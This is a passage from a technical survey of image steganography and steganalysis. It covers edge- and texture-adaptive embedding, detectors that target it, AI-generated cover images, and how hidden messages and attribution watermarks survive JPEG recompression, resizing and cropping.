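where $P_{FA}$ is the false positive rate, $P_{MD}$ is the share of message-carrying images that the detector misses, and the minimum is over all thresholds. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 0%, so the sender wants a high number.

### A bump in the histogram

Luo, Huang and Huang tested their edge-adaptive method on 6,000 natural images, against three detectors built for particular embedding methods and four general ones. Their method was harder to detect than ordinary LSB matching and older methods that favoured edges. The general detectors of the time were small by later standards, and these four used between 72 and 156 statistics per image.

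Zhu, Zhang and Wan (2013), in *A special detector for the edge adaptive image steganography*, then defeated the method with a detector made specifically for it. The detector uses the histogram of differences between neighbouring pixels, where the method leaves an abnormal increase at one position.

That increase arises when the sender repairs pairs that embedding has pushed below the threshold $T$. The repair changes pixel values only by even amounts, so it can move a pair from $T-1$ to $T+1$ or higher, but not back to $T$.

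Suppose an image has 1,000 pairs at each difference near the threshold. Embedding leaves the difference unchanged in a quarter of the pairs it uses. It raises the difference by 1 in three eighths of them and lowers it by 1 in the other three eighths.

| Difference | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|
| $T-1$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $T$ | 1,000 | 625 |
| $T+1$ | 1,000 | at least 1,125 |

Only 250 of the pairs at $T$ stay there, and 375 come down from $T+1$. None come up from $T-1$, because the sender doesn't touch those pairs. In an ordinary photograph this part of the histogram falls smoothly, so a dip followed by a bump stands out.

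*Improved Algorithm of Edge Adaptive Image Steganography* (Huang, Zhong and Huang, 2013) describes an earlier attack by Tan and colleagues on the same flaw. The attack fits a smooth curve to the histogram and looks for a sudden departure from it. The secret rotation of the blocks gives little protection, since the analyst can repeat the test with every block turned by 90 degrees. The attack worked even at 0.05 bits per pixel, or about 13,000 bits in a 512 by 512 image.

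Huang and colleagues responded by using the key to choose the pairs at random within 3 by 3 blocks. At 0.10 bits per pixel, the attack then did little better than guessing. The repair step still produces the bump, but an analyst without the key can't tell which pairs to count. General detectors did about equally well against the old and new versions, so the improvement protected the sender only from this attack.

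### Texture against clean edges

The rich model was a harder test. Holub and colleagues hid messages of 0.05 to 0.5 bits per pixel in 10,000 greyscale photographs from eight cameras and trained detectors on the results. Ordinary LSB matching did badly at every payload, and Luo's method was only marginally better, so most of the advantage that Luo and colleagues had found in 2010 was gone.

The likely reason is that Luo's method favours clean edges, where some of the rich model's predictors work very well.

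S-UNIWARD, which avoids clean edges and writes in texture, was much harder to detect. At 0.4 bits per pixel, about 13 kilobytes in a 512 by 512 image, the rich-model detector was wrong 20% of the time. WOW, which hides data in much the same places, did practically as well. Both were clearly harder to detect than HUGO, although a later version of HUGO came close at large payloads.

The choice of filter also mattered, because a sender who measures texture badly loses much of the benefit of hiding changes in it. When Holub and colleagues replaced S-UNIWARD's wavelet filters with the simplest kind, which compare only adjacent pixels, the detector's error fell from 20% to 7%.

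Longer messages are also easier to detect, but detectability does not rise steadily with length. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, studied detectors that estimate the length of a hidden message. In some pictures, such a detector may not respond until the message is long enough that the changes extend into regions where they are easier to detect. A message that is safe in a picture full of gravel and foliage can therefore be risky in one that is mostly sky.

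A detector with a 20% error rate gives weak evidence about a single photo, but it can expose someone who sends many. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of photos without messages and misses 20% of photos with them. If a censor checks 1,000 holiday photos and one carries a message, the detector will probably flag that one, but it will also flag about 200 others. If one prisoner sends 100 photos that all carry long messages, the detector will flag about 80 of them, compared with about 20 of 100 message-free photos from another prisoner.

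### Streaks in the selection channel

The rich-model detector missed the streaks in the selection channel of S-UNIWARD's first version. Its error rate was 20% on both that version and the corrected one. The detector pools its statistics over the whole image, so it can't compare one streak with the next.

*Further study on the security of S-UNIWARD* (2014) introduced an attack that makes this comparison. The analyst knows how S-UNIWARD computes its probabilities and can run the same calculation on the suspect image. The image may already contain a message, but changing pixel values by 1 hardly affects the result. The analyst doesn't know the payload, but assuming 0.4 bits per pixel worked well over a wide range of payloads.

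The program then sorts pairs of neighbouring pixels into three groups. In the first, both pixels have a probability of change below 5%. In the second, both probabilities are above 6%. In the third, one is below 5% and the other above 6%. For each group, the program counts how often the two pixels differ by each amount from −10 to +10, counting larger differences as −10 or +10. This gives 21 counts per group, or 63 in all.

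The streaks run through the same patch of gravel, so the pixels that S-UNIWARD leaves unchanged are a sample of the gravel before embedding. If the pixels in the high-probability streaks have more large differences than their neighbours, someone has probably changed them.

With these 63 numbers, the detector's error at 0.4 bits per pixel was 2%, compared with 20% for the rich model, which uses 34,671 numbers. Raising S-UNIWARD's constant $\sigma$ to 1 removed the streaks, and the error of the 63-number attack rose to 45%, close to guessing. Holub and colleagues thought a similar attack on J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version, was probably not feasible. Changing one DCT coefficient affects a patch of 23 by 23 wavelet coefficients, and the streaks average out over such a large area.

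### Looking harder where the sender writes

The flaw was easy to repair, but the analyst's trick works more generally. An adaptive method uses a rule to choose where to embed changes, and anyone who knows the rule can estimate those locations.

For example, suppose a sender writes only in one tenth of an image of 250,000 pixels. A count over the whole image includes 225,000 pixels that carry no message and add only chance variation. If all pixels contribute equally to the variation, it grows with the square root of the number of pixels counted, so leaving out the unused pixels reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, without losing any of the signal.

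A real selection channel has no sharp border between used and unused pixels, so detectors weight the pixels instead. An ordinary rich model adds 1 to a count each time a certain combination of errors occurs. A version that uses the selection channel adds more where a change is likely and less where it is unlikely, so the gravel dominates the statistics and the sky contributes almost nothing.

In *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images* (2014), Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues tested a detector that takes into account where changes are likely. Overly adaptive methods seemed more vulnerable to it than methods that spread their changes more evenly. Luo's method suggests why. At 0.05 bits per pixel, it puts the whole message into 5% of the pixels and changes 37.5% of those. With the same two-bits-per-pair rule, a sender who spread the message evenly would change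 fewer than 2% of the pixels in any region. Concentrating the changes therefore makes them easier to detect for an analyst who knows where to look, although it helps against one who looks everywhere.

A prediction error depends on several pixels, so the probability that embedding changes a single pixel is a poor guide to how much the error will change. *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features* (Denemark, Fridrich and Comesaña-Alfaro, 2016) instead weighted each error by the change expected from embedding, which improved detection of four adaptive methods.

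For JPEG images, Denemark, Boroumand and Fridrich used a similar weight and found that it substantially improved detection of every method they tested, especially at small payloads. This makes sense because a short message occupies only the best hiding places, so unweighted statistics come mostly from pixels without a message. As the message grows, the changes spread, and knowing where they are most likely helps less.

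Random placement is still a poor choice, because even a detector that ignores the selection channel easily finds ordinary LSB matching. The sender should prefer texture, but less strongly than would be best against such a detector.

### Neural detectors

People choose the predictors and statistics in a rich model, whereas a neural network such as SRNet learns both from examples. Wu and Wang say SRNet is widely used as a baseline because it gives stable results and works against many embedding methods. Unlike most networks for recognising objects, SRNet keeps the image at full resolution in its first layers, because averaging neighbouring pixels there would wipe out the changes of 1 it has to find.

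Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025), in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, recount an earlier finding that some neural networks can identify a JPEG with a hidden message from a handful of changes, occasionally from just one. This happened with J-MiPOD, which derives its changes from a statistical model of the image, but not with J-UNIWARD, even though the image source and type of network were the same. A cost function can therefore be good on average and still occasionally allow a change that almost never occurs in a clean image.

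The main weakness of trained detectors is their training data. A detector that learned from one camera's pictures may do badly on another's, because sensors, sharpening, noise reduction and compression all affect the fine variation it measures. Researchers call this cover-source mismatch. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues studied it in modern neural detectors in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*. These should cope with new sources better than older detectors do, but the mismatch harms them too.

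Laboratory results tend to overstate how well detection works in practice, because the analyst usually knows the embedding method, the payload and the source of the images. Holub and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is artificial in this way.

### AI-generated cover images

Image generators are a new source of cover images, and their output is very different from a camera's. A camera's sensor adds noise everywhere, including in a clear sky. *A Single Simple Patch is All You Need for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports that generators focus on complex details and neglect this noise in simple areas. Its detector applies the rich model's filters to the simplest patch in an image and uses the result to tell generated images from photographs.

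This difference could help a sender, because a detector trained on photographs will be less reliable on generated images. But if the smooth areas of generated images have less noise, prediction errors there are smaller, and any change should stand out more to a detector trained on generated images.

In *Are Deepfakes a Game-changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?*, Méreur, Mallet and Cogranne (2024) tested a wide range of generators. They concluded that steganographers can use generated covers to exploit cover-source mismatch significantly, but that analysts have ways to reduce the problem.

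*How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, a later master's thesis by Pristauz-Telsnigg, gives a more mixed picture. It tested an off-the-shelf neural detector, trained on photographs from more than forty cameras, on 10,000 colour JPEGs from each of four diffusion models. It then retrained the detector on each generator's images. The table shows the error at the best threshold for each case, for messages hidden with J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. For the retrained detectors, it leaves out tests on the generator used in retraining, because those seem to include training images.

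| Source of the images | Photo-trained, JPEG quality 75 | Photo-trained, quality 95 | Retrained, quality 75 | Retrained, quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper | 11% | 46% | 4–6% | 11–17% |
| PixArt | 19% | 45% | 3–4% | 13–16% |
| Playground | 19% | 49% | 6–8% | 16–17% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% | 49% | 10–15% | 28–29% |
| Real photographs | 27% | 47% | not tested | not tested |

At quality 75, the photo-trained detector did better on images from three of the four generators than on photographs. Mismatch alone can't explain this, because the photographs came from the collection used to train the detector. With J-MiPOD at quality 75, the detector did worse on generated images, with errors of 29% to 37%, compared with 26% on photographs. At quality 95, it was close to guessing on all the images with either method.

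Even these figures overstate how well the photo-trained detector would work in practice, because an analyst couldn't find the best threshold for an unknown source. At quality 95, Stable Diffusion images with J-UNIWARD messages scored an average of 0.94 out of 1, but the error at the best threshold was 49%, so the clean images must have scored almost as high. An analyst who flagged every image scoring above 0.5 would have wrongly flagged at least four out of five clean images.

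Retraining the detector helped a lot, even when its training data included no images from the generator it was tested on. An analyst who expects AI-generated covers can therefore recover much of the detection performance lost to the mismatch. But the thesis doesn't include the same retraining on photographs, so it doesn't show whether generated images are worse than photographs at hiding changes once the analyst is prepared for them.

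The conflict with Méreur and colleagues' results may be partly due to image format. According to the thesis, they used uncompressed greyscale images, while JPEG compression evens out some of the differences between sources. The generator also matters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the hardest of the four for every photo-trained and retrained detector in the table, apart from a near tie at quality 95, so a result from one model is weak evidence about AI images in general.

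A sender who controls the generator can also disguise the changes as the generator's own variation. Running it several times with slightly different settings produces nearly identical pictures that vary more in some places than in others. *GIFDL* (2025) trains a network to make its changes look like this variation, so an analyst who sees only the final picture can't easily tell a hidden bit from a slightly different run. Detectors made more errors against GIFDL than against earlier methods that learned in a similar way where to make changes.

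Other methods use no cover image and build the message into the generation process. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* that diffusion-based methods of this kind resist traditional steganalysis well. These methods don't change the pixels of an existing picture by 1, so the usual traces are missing.

The message can still leave a trace outside the finished pixels. Many diffusion models work in a latent space, a compressed numerical description that the model turns into pixels at the end. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) attacks a scheme that is practically undetectable in the finished pictures by working back to this description and combining the evidence from several images. The paper also proposes a repair, as happened with S-UNIWARD's streaks.

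## What do compression, resizing and cropping do to changes made in edges?

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that the receiver gets the image exactly as the sender saved it. But many online platforms recompress pictures to save space, shrink them to fit a screen and crop them for previews.

Recovery of a hidden message can fail in three ways. The processing can erase the changes. The receiver can look for the message in the wrong pixels, because the altered picture has slightly different edges. And the decoder can turn one wrong digit into several wrong bits. Hiding the message in edges or texture prevents none of these failures, and makes the second possible.

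### JPEG compression

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by storing fine detail only roughly. The encoder (the program that writes the file) calculates the DCT coefficient for each of the 64 wave patterns in an 8 by 8 block, divides it by the quantisation step for that pattern and rounds the result to a whole number. It then packs these numbers into a file without further loss.

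If a coefficient is 37 and its step is 12, the encoder divides 37 by 12, gets about 3.08, and stores 3. Software that opens the file multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 36, as it would for any coefficient between 30 and 42. It then adds up the waves, rounds each pixel to a whole number, and sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.

In the version that Holub and colleagues use, the coefficient for the pattern $(k,l)$ is

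$$C_{kl} = \frac{w_k w_l}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7}\cos\frac{\pi k(2i+1)}{16}\,\cos\frac{\pi l(2j+1)}{16}\,P_{ij}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The numbers $k$ and $l$ run from 0 to 7 and count the half-cycles of the wave down and across the block. The weight $w_0$ is $1/\sqrt2$, and the other weights are 1.

Raising a single pixel by 1 changes only one term of the sum. Neither cosine can exceed 1, so no coefficient moves by more than 0.25. At quality 50, the standard steps for brightness range from 10 to 121, so even the smallest step is 40 times the largest possible shift.

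In the sky, every coefficient except the one for average brightness is close to 0. A shift of 0.25 won't bring it near 5, where it would start to round up, so the change almost always disappears. In gravel, a coefficient may be close to a rounding threshold. With a step of 12, the encoder stores 17.9 as 1 and 18.1 as 2, so a small shift can raise the stored value. That strengthens a wave by 12 across all 64 pixels, but it doesn't restore the change to the one pixel. The last digits of the pixel values, which carried the message, come out practically at random.

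Gentler compression offers limited help. Common encoders roughly halve the steps at quality 75 and divide them by ten at quality 95, where they range from 1 to 12. Even at quality 95, the largest possible shift is only a quarter of the smallest step.

### A change large enough to survive

To survive reliably, a change has to move a coefficient by about a full step. Suppose a wave with a peak of 3 that varies both down and across the block is added to all 64 pixels. The squared cosines add up to 4 in each direction, so the wave raises its own coefficient by 3 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 12 and doesn't change the other 63. For the coarsest such wave, which has half a cycle in each direction, the step at quality 50 is also 12. Its stored value therefore goes up by 1 whatever the coefficient's original value, apart from small errors from rounding pixels to whole numbers.

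The total squared change in the block is 144, compared with 1 for the single pixel. If every block carried such a wave, the PSNR would be about 45 dB, which is a close match to the original. But a wave with a step of 121 would need a peak of about 30, which would be easy to see in the sky. JPEG alters the finest detail most, which is also where texture hides changes best.

The quantization steps are the same for every block in the picture, so a busy block doesn't protect a small change any better than a smooth one does. The advantage of a busy block is that it can hide a larger change.

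### Saving a JPEG twice

J-UNIWARD and similar methods make their changes in the stored coefficients, so the sender's own compression does not damage them. The damage occurs when a platform opens the file and compresses it again.

If the platform uses different steps, many of the stored numbers change. For example, a stored 3 with a step of 12 stands for 36. With a step of 10, the platform divides 36 by 10 and rounds the result, 3.6, to 4, so the last binary digit flips from 1 to 0.

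If the platform uses the same steps, most of the stored numbers come back unchanged. Opening the file rounds each pixel, which adds errors of up to 0.5 in either direction. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and so do the errors they cause in the DCT coefficients. With a step of 10, a coefficient would have to move by 5 before the encoder stored a different number, and rounding errors almost never move it that far. With a step of 1, as at quality 100, a move of 0.5 is enough, and about 8% of coefficients would move that far.

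*On the Application of Coding to Adaptive Steganography* (Kin-Cleaves, 2020) measured these errors on 512 by 512 photographs and also found more of them at higher quality. A heavily compressed image can therefore be the safer carrier, but only if the platform recompresses it with exactly the sender's settings.

### Resizing and cropping

Most programs shrink an image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Halving the gravel patch from the first section would merge the pixels 134, 101, 92 and 148 into one pixel with their average, 118.75. If the sender had raised 134 to 135, the average would be 119. The program rounds to a whole number, so it saves 119 in both cases and the change is lost.

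Broad patterns do better. The table shows how much of a wave remains when a program averages pixels in pairs along one direction.

| Wave repeats every | Strength after averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 71% |
| 8 pixels | 92% |
| 16 pixels | 98% |

Enlarging the picture to its old size doesn't bring the lost detail back. Some programs shrink an image by keeping only every second pixel, so a change to a pixel survives either completely or not at all. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* (Butora, Puteaux and Bas, 2022) describes methods that change only the pixels a known resizing program will keep or, if the program averages pixels, those that contribute most to the averages.

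Cropping removes pixels, along with any part of the message they carry. If the message is spread evenly, cutting off a third of the picture removes about a third of the message. An edge-adaptive message may sit almost entirely in one textured area, such as gravel at the bottom of the picture, so a cut of the same size could remove nearly all of the message or nearly none, depending on which part of the picture is lost.

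Cropping shifts the positions of the remaining pixels without changing their values. In the short row of pixels from the second section, the roofline pair was (42, 197). If someone cuts one column off the left side, the receiver pairs the dark pixel with the sky pixel before it and the bright one with the gravel pixel after it. The two values in each new pair differ by more than the threshold of 31, so the receiver would accept both pairs and read two bits from each, with no sign that anything was wrong.

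Methods that use DCT coefficients have the same problem with blocks. Unless the crop removes a multiple of 8 pixels from both the left and the top, the new blocks straddle the old ones, and the coefficients that held the message no longer exist. A receiver has to restore the original position and scale before it can read the message. The adaptive methods in the second section include no way to do this.

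### When the receiver finds different edges

Compression leaves every pixel in its place, but it can change which pixels look like edges. In Battikh and colleagues' example, the sender readjusted a pair to (141, 128) to keep the difference above the threshold of 12. The pair carries the bits 1, 0. If compression then changes it to (140, 129), the difference falls to 11 and the receiver skips the pair.

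Even if every other pair gets through intact, the receiver now puts all the later bits in the wrong place.

| Place in the message | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits sent | 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| Bits read | 01 | 11 | 00 | from the next pair |

From this point on, about half of the bits are right, which is no better than guessing. The opposite error occurs when compression pushes an unused pair up to the threshold and the receiver reads two bits that nobody wrote. After one error of each kind, the bits are back in their places, but everything between the two errors is scrambled. Ordinary error-correcting codes don't help much because they are designed to correct wrong bits, not missing or extra ones.

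The repair step makes this worse because it leaves unusually many pairs just above the threshold, where a change of 1 or 2 can push them below it. A sender could keep all pairs well away from the threshold, but this would require more and larger changes and leave a gap in the histogram that analysts inspect. Ignoring the last binary digit when searching for edges, as Couchot and colleagues do, protects the edge map from the sender's own changes but not from compression, which also alters the higher digits.

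Published error rates for edge-based methods are scarce. The closest figures come from *A Secure and Robust Compressed Domain Video Steganography for Intra- and Inter-Frames*, which tested several methods on video. One of them, pixel-value differencing, hides more bits in pairs of pixels that differ more. The receiver uses the difference to work out how many bits to read, so a small error in the difference can change the number of bits read as well as their values.

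| Test clip | Wrong bits after compression |
|---|---|
| Suzie | 0% |
| Miss America | 1.4% |
| Foreman | 3.6% |
| Silent | 7.3% |
| Stefan | 38% |
| Football | 48% |

The last two clips show sport, with much detail and fast movement, while the other four each show one person. Error rates of 38% and 48% are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Bit-plane complexity segmentation, which also favours busy areas but doesn't read its bits from differences, got fewer than 1% of bits wrong on every clip. So the difference-based reading rule may cause more of the errors than the busy areas do.

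There is even less evidence about resizing and cropping. Kin-Cleaves, Butora and colleagues, and the other researchers discussed below tested their message-hiding methods against compression, noise, filtering or contrast changes, but reported no error rates after resizing or cropping.

### One wrong digit, several wrong bits

Syndrome-trellis codes avoid the problem of mismatched edge maps, because the receiver computes parities over all the pixels or coefficients and doesn't need to know which ones the sender preferred to change. But each digit may count towards several parities. In the miniature code in the second section, the first pixel counts towards the first two message bits, so if compression flips its last digit, both bits come out wrong.

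Kin-Cleaves derives how far errors spread. If a share $p_e$ of the digits arrive wrong, the share of wrong message bits is approximately

$$p_s \approx p_e\,\frac{a\,n}{l},$$

where $n$ is the number of digits in the image, $l$ is the number of message bits, and $a$ is the average number of parities that each digit counts towards. For larger error rates, one has to allow for errors that cancel out, which gives

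$$p_s = \frac{1-(1-2ap_e/l)^n}{2}.$$

The table uses this formula for an image with 262,144 digits and a code of height 8, half filled with ones, so $a$ is 4.

| Wrong digits in the image | Wrong bits, 26,214-bit message | Wrong bits, 52,429-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 28% | 16% |

The shorter message is more fragile because the code computes each of its bits from more digits. This lets the sender choose less detectable changes but also leaves more digits that can go wrong. Senders usually encrypt their messages, so a single wrong bit can make the whole text unreadable, as Butora and colleagues point out.

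### Adding redundancy

Three remedies follow from the formula: use fewer pixels, use a sparser code, or lengthen the message with check bits. Kin-Cleaves tried all three on 1,000 JPEG images at quality 75, with J-UNIWARD costs and 0.1% of the digits flipped at random. Each reduced the errors but increased the distortion. Not using a syndrome-trellis code gave the best balance between the two, but even a message of 2,000 bits then caused a distortion of about 3 million. For comparison, an older detector had an error of 46%, close to guessing, on an ordinary adaptive message with a distortion of 0.8 million, and an error of 24% on one with a distortion of 6.8 million.

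In *Adaptive Steganography in the Noisy Channel with Dual-Syndrome Trellis Codes*, Kin-Cleaves and Ker (2018) proposed making the pixels satisfy two sets of parities. One set encodes the message, and the other has values that the receiver knows in advance, such as all even. If some of these known parities come out odd, the receiver looks for the fewest flips that would make them even again, makes those flips, and then reads the message.

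For example, with seven pixels and three well-chosen parities, a single wrong pixel breaks a combination of parities unique to that pixel, so the receiver can tell which one to correct. However, three of the seven digits can then no longer be used to carry the message or to avoid conspicuous changes.

Kin-Cleaves compared the dual code with an ordinary syndrome-trellis code, after adding a Reed–Solomon code, the type of error correction used on compact discs, to each. At equal distortion, the dual code usually gave slightly fewer wrong bits for short messages when 0.1% of the digits were wrong, and far fewer when 1% were wrong. For longer messages, the ordinary combination could do better, but only with distortion that would be easy to detect. The errors in these tests were random flips, whereas a real platform's errors are partly predictable. The tests also didn't include a detector, so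 detectability was only estimated from distortion.

### Making larger changes

The schemes DMAS and GMAS make each change large enough to survive compression. Both use a watermarking technique called dither modulation. Yin and Ke (2020) explain it with a number line in *Robust adaptive steganography based on dither modulation and modification with re-compression*. The sender divides the line into intervals as wide as the quantisation step, and a coefficient stands for 0 if it falls in an even-numbered interval and 1 if it falls in an odd-numbered one.

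If the step is 12, interval 0 runs from 0 to 12, interval 1 from 12 to 24, and so on. A coefficient of 27 lies in interval 2 and stands for 0. To make it stand for 1, DMAS moves it to 18, the middle of interval 1. The receiver will still read the right bit if compression then shifts the coefficient by less than 6 in either direction.

GMAS could also move it to 42, the middle of interval 3, which is further away but may be less conspicuous. According to *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (2024), GMAS multiplies the J-UNIWARD cost per unit of movement by the distance. It then adds Reed–Solomon check bits to the message and embeds everything with a syndrome-trellis code.

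DMAS writes in the middle frequencies, where bits survive well but changes are easier to detect, and GMAS extends this range towards lower frequencies. Both have to carry check bits as well as the message. In *Enhancing Reliability and Efficiency for Real-time Robust Adaptive Steganography*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues needed fewer check bits because they computed them from the finished sequence of digits.

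Yin and Ke found that most of the errors occur in coefficients that the sender never changed. For example, the sender leaves a coefficient of 23.8 alone because it already stands for 1, but a shift of 0.3 then turns it into a 0. They therefore compressed the image themselves, moved any coefficients that had crossed into another interval back to the middle of the right one, and did all of this twice. This reduced errors enough that they could use lower-frequency coefficients than GMAS does. For messages above 0.03 bits per non-zero coefficient, one of two detectors made clearly more mistakes than it did with GMAS, while the other was hardly affected. For shorter messages, the new scheme produced slightly more errors than GMAS and was slightly easier to detect.

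In *Improving Dither Modulation based Robust Steganography by Overflow Suppression*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) traced the errors mainly to pixels that end up below 0 or above 255 when software opens the file. Cutting such a pixel back to the limit disturbs every coefficient in its block. When they increased the penalty for changes that push pixels past these limits, the message was much harder to detect than with GMAS and about as robust as with GMAS.

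These results improve on a weak baseline. Butora and colleagues cite a similar combination of watermarking and J-UNIWARD, for which a detector's error was only 5% at quality 75 and 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient. At quality 95, 19% of the message bits were still wrong.

### Compressing before the platform does

If a platform always compresses images in the same way, the sender can compress the cover image that way several times before hiding anything in it. Each round changes fewer coefficients than the one before, so the platform's compression then does little damage. This is called transport channel matching. Yin and Ke describe it as highly robust, with a large capacity, since it needs only modest error correction. But repeated compression makes an image statistically different from an ordinary photograph, which can expose the sender even before the image contains a message.

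In another method, the sender compresses the original with the platform's settings, hides the message in the compressed copy, and then adjusts the original so that the platform's compression will produce exactly that copy. The receiver gets a file with no errors and only the usual traces of embedding. But the uploaded version contains large adjustments that an analyst with access to it could detect.

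*Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023) objects to methods that adapt to a particular channel because an analyst can build a detector aimed at them and the sender has to work out exactly how the platform's encoder behaves.

### Testing every change in advance

Butora and colleagues' method requires knowing the encoder, and uses that knowledge to rule out all errors. The sender runs the platform's encoder locally and checks what would happen to each coefficient. The sender allows a change only if the encoder would preserve the coefficient both with and without it, and if the change wouldn't disturb anything already written. All other changes get an infinite penalty, so the code avoids them.

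Changing one coefficient can affect others in the same block. The program therefore handles one coefficient per block at a time, in 64 rounds, and checks after each round that the coefficients it handled earlier are still safe. It runs the encoder 384 times in all, which takes about 10 seconds for a 512 by 512 image on a laptop. The receiver reads the message in the usual way and needs no extra information.

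The method suits at least one real service, the workplace messaging app Slack. Slack recompressed images exactly as the free program ImageMagick does, so the sender could predict the result without uploading anything.

At quality 75, the receiver recovered every message in full, up to 0.6 bits per non-zero coefficient. At quality 95, it recovered the full message from 96% of images at 0.1 bits per coefficient and from 73% at 0.6. At quality 100, recovery always failed because the syndrome-trellis code couldn't avoid all the forbidden changes. The sender can check for such failures beforehand and choose another image. Two earlier methods designed to survive compression delivered no message intact at any of these quality levels.

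The table compares the detection error of SRNet, the neural detector from the previous section, on this method and on UERD, the ordinary method it builds on, in images that no platform had recompressed.

| Bits per non-zero coefficient | Robust, quality 75 | Ordinary, quality 75 | Robust, quality 95 | Ordinary, quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 12% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 4% | 14% | 12% |
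| 0.3 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 3% |

The guarantee does not make short messages easier to detect. With longer messages at quality 95, the sender runs out of safe places and has to use conspicuous ones, but neither method hides a long message well.

The guarantee covers recompression with known settings but not resizing. It also fails with encoders that adjust coefficients after rounding to make the file smaller. Butora and colleagues extended the method to platforms that blur or sharpen an image slightly before compressing it. The messages still arrived without errors, but so few places were safe to change that, for messages of 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient, a detector's error rate dropped to 3% at quality 75 and 1% at quality 95.

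Later work has focused on the codes. *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography Using Steganographic Polar Codes* (2023) combines the errorless scheme with polar codes, an alternative to syndrome-trellis codes. *Pixel-Sensitive and Robust Steganography Based on Polar Codes* uses polar codes to protect against noise, including noise added by an adversary.

### Regenerating the cover image

If the cover image is AI-generated, the receiver can avoid mismatched edge maps in another way, by generating the same picture again. *RFNNS* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses this method to hide a small picture in the cover image.

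The sender and receiver use a shared secret key and text prompt to generate the same cover image. A program divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and scores the texture of each. For every pixel, it records which of the eight neighbours are at least as bright, which gives one of 256 possible patterns. A block's score is the entropy of its patterns, a measure of how varied they are, and the program selects the blocks that score at least 4.5. The receiver runs the same program on the clean regenerated cover, so compressing the sent image can't affect the choice of blocks.

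The sender fills the chosen blocks with a faint disturbance, adjusted over 1,500 rounds until a neural network with fixed random weights turns it into the secret picture. During these rounds, the program simulates the compression, noise or contrast changes that the image may undergo in transit. The receiver subtracts the regenerated cover from the received image and feeds the difference to the same network. A few errors only make the secret picture grainier, whereas they could ruin an encrypted text.

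Cheng and colleagues tested the scheme on 3,000 Stable Diffusion images and also ran it without the texture selection. The table gives the results for the smaller of two payloads, a 128 by 128 colour picture in a 512 by 512 cover.

| PSNR | Whole image | Textured blocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Sent image against cover | 30.0 dB | 41.5 dB |
| Recovered secret, no processing | 39.6 dB | 34.1 dB |
| Recovered secret, JPEG quality 90 | 31.5 dB | 29.3 dB |
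| Recovered secret, JPEG quality 70 | 27.9 dB | 27.0 dB |

Choosing textured blocks made the sent image much closer to the cover but the recovered secret somewhat worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute the worse recovery to the smaller area available for the disturbance. But with the larger payload, a 256 by 256 picture, the results after JPEG compression were slightly better with texture selection than without it.

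Preparing an image for JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered the PSNR of the sent image from 41.5 to 26.0 dB, a far larger drop than choosing the blocks caused. The scheme was harder to detect than earlier ones of its type, but one neural detector still classified 90% of images correctly at the larger payload after training on just 100 pairs. The subtraction also needs the two images to line up pixel by pixel, so the receiver would have to undo any resizing or cropping first.

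### Attribution marks on social platforms

Guan and colleagues compared simpler methods for tracing a harmful post back to the person who generated the image. They marked 1,100 images with each of five methods and with TrustMark, then compressed them to quality 50.

| Method | Where the mark goes | Identified after JPEG, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LSB | Last digits of blue values | 0% |
| DCT | Medium-fine waves in 8 by 8 blocks | 0% |
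| Wavelet | Wavelet coefficients | 0% |
| Spread spectrum, pixels | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.8% |
| Spread spectrum, wavelet | Faint pattern in the coarse part of the image | 77.4% |
| TrustMark | Changes chosen by a neural network | 55.3% |

The comparison is uneven because the three methods that scored 0% had to deliver a complete digital signature, made with a 1,024-bit key, without any errors. If 99.9% of the bits had been right, only about 36% of the signatures would have been intact. The spread-spectrum methods carried a 32-bit fingerprint and needed only an approximate match. After blurring, the wavelet version had between 1 and 7 wrong bits out of 32. If the detector accepts up to 7 wrong bits, about one unmarked image in 950 will pass by chance, which is far too many to justify accusing someone of making a harmful post.

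Some of the other results are doubtful. Guan and colleagues report that LSB marks survived resizing to 80% in every image, although averaging should have scrambled the last digits of the pixel values. Their table also shows the marks surviving a blur every time, but according to the text, none did. Even the TrustMark figure for compression is uncertain, because they describe that test as future work in the text. They also simulated all the edits on a stand-in dataset, without uploading anything to a platform.

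The methods still differ under compression as the JPEG arithmetic predicts. A mark that needs every small change to survive fails, while one that adds up faint evidence from thousands of pixels can lose much of it and remain readable. The most successful method in the table does not adapt to edges or texture, so it puts as much of its pattern in smooth sky as in gravel.

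## Why do provenance watermarks also favour edges and texture, and what does it cost them?

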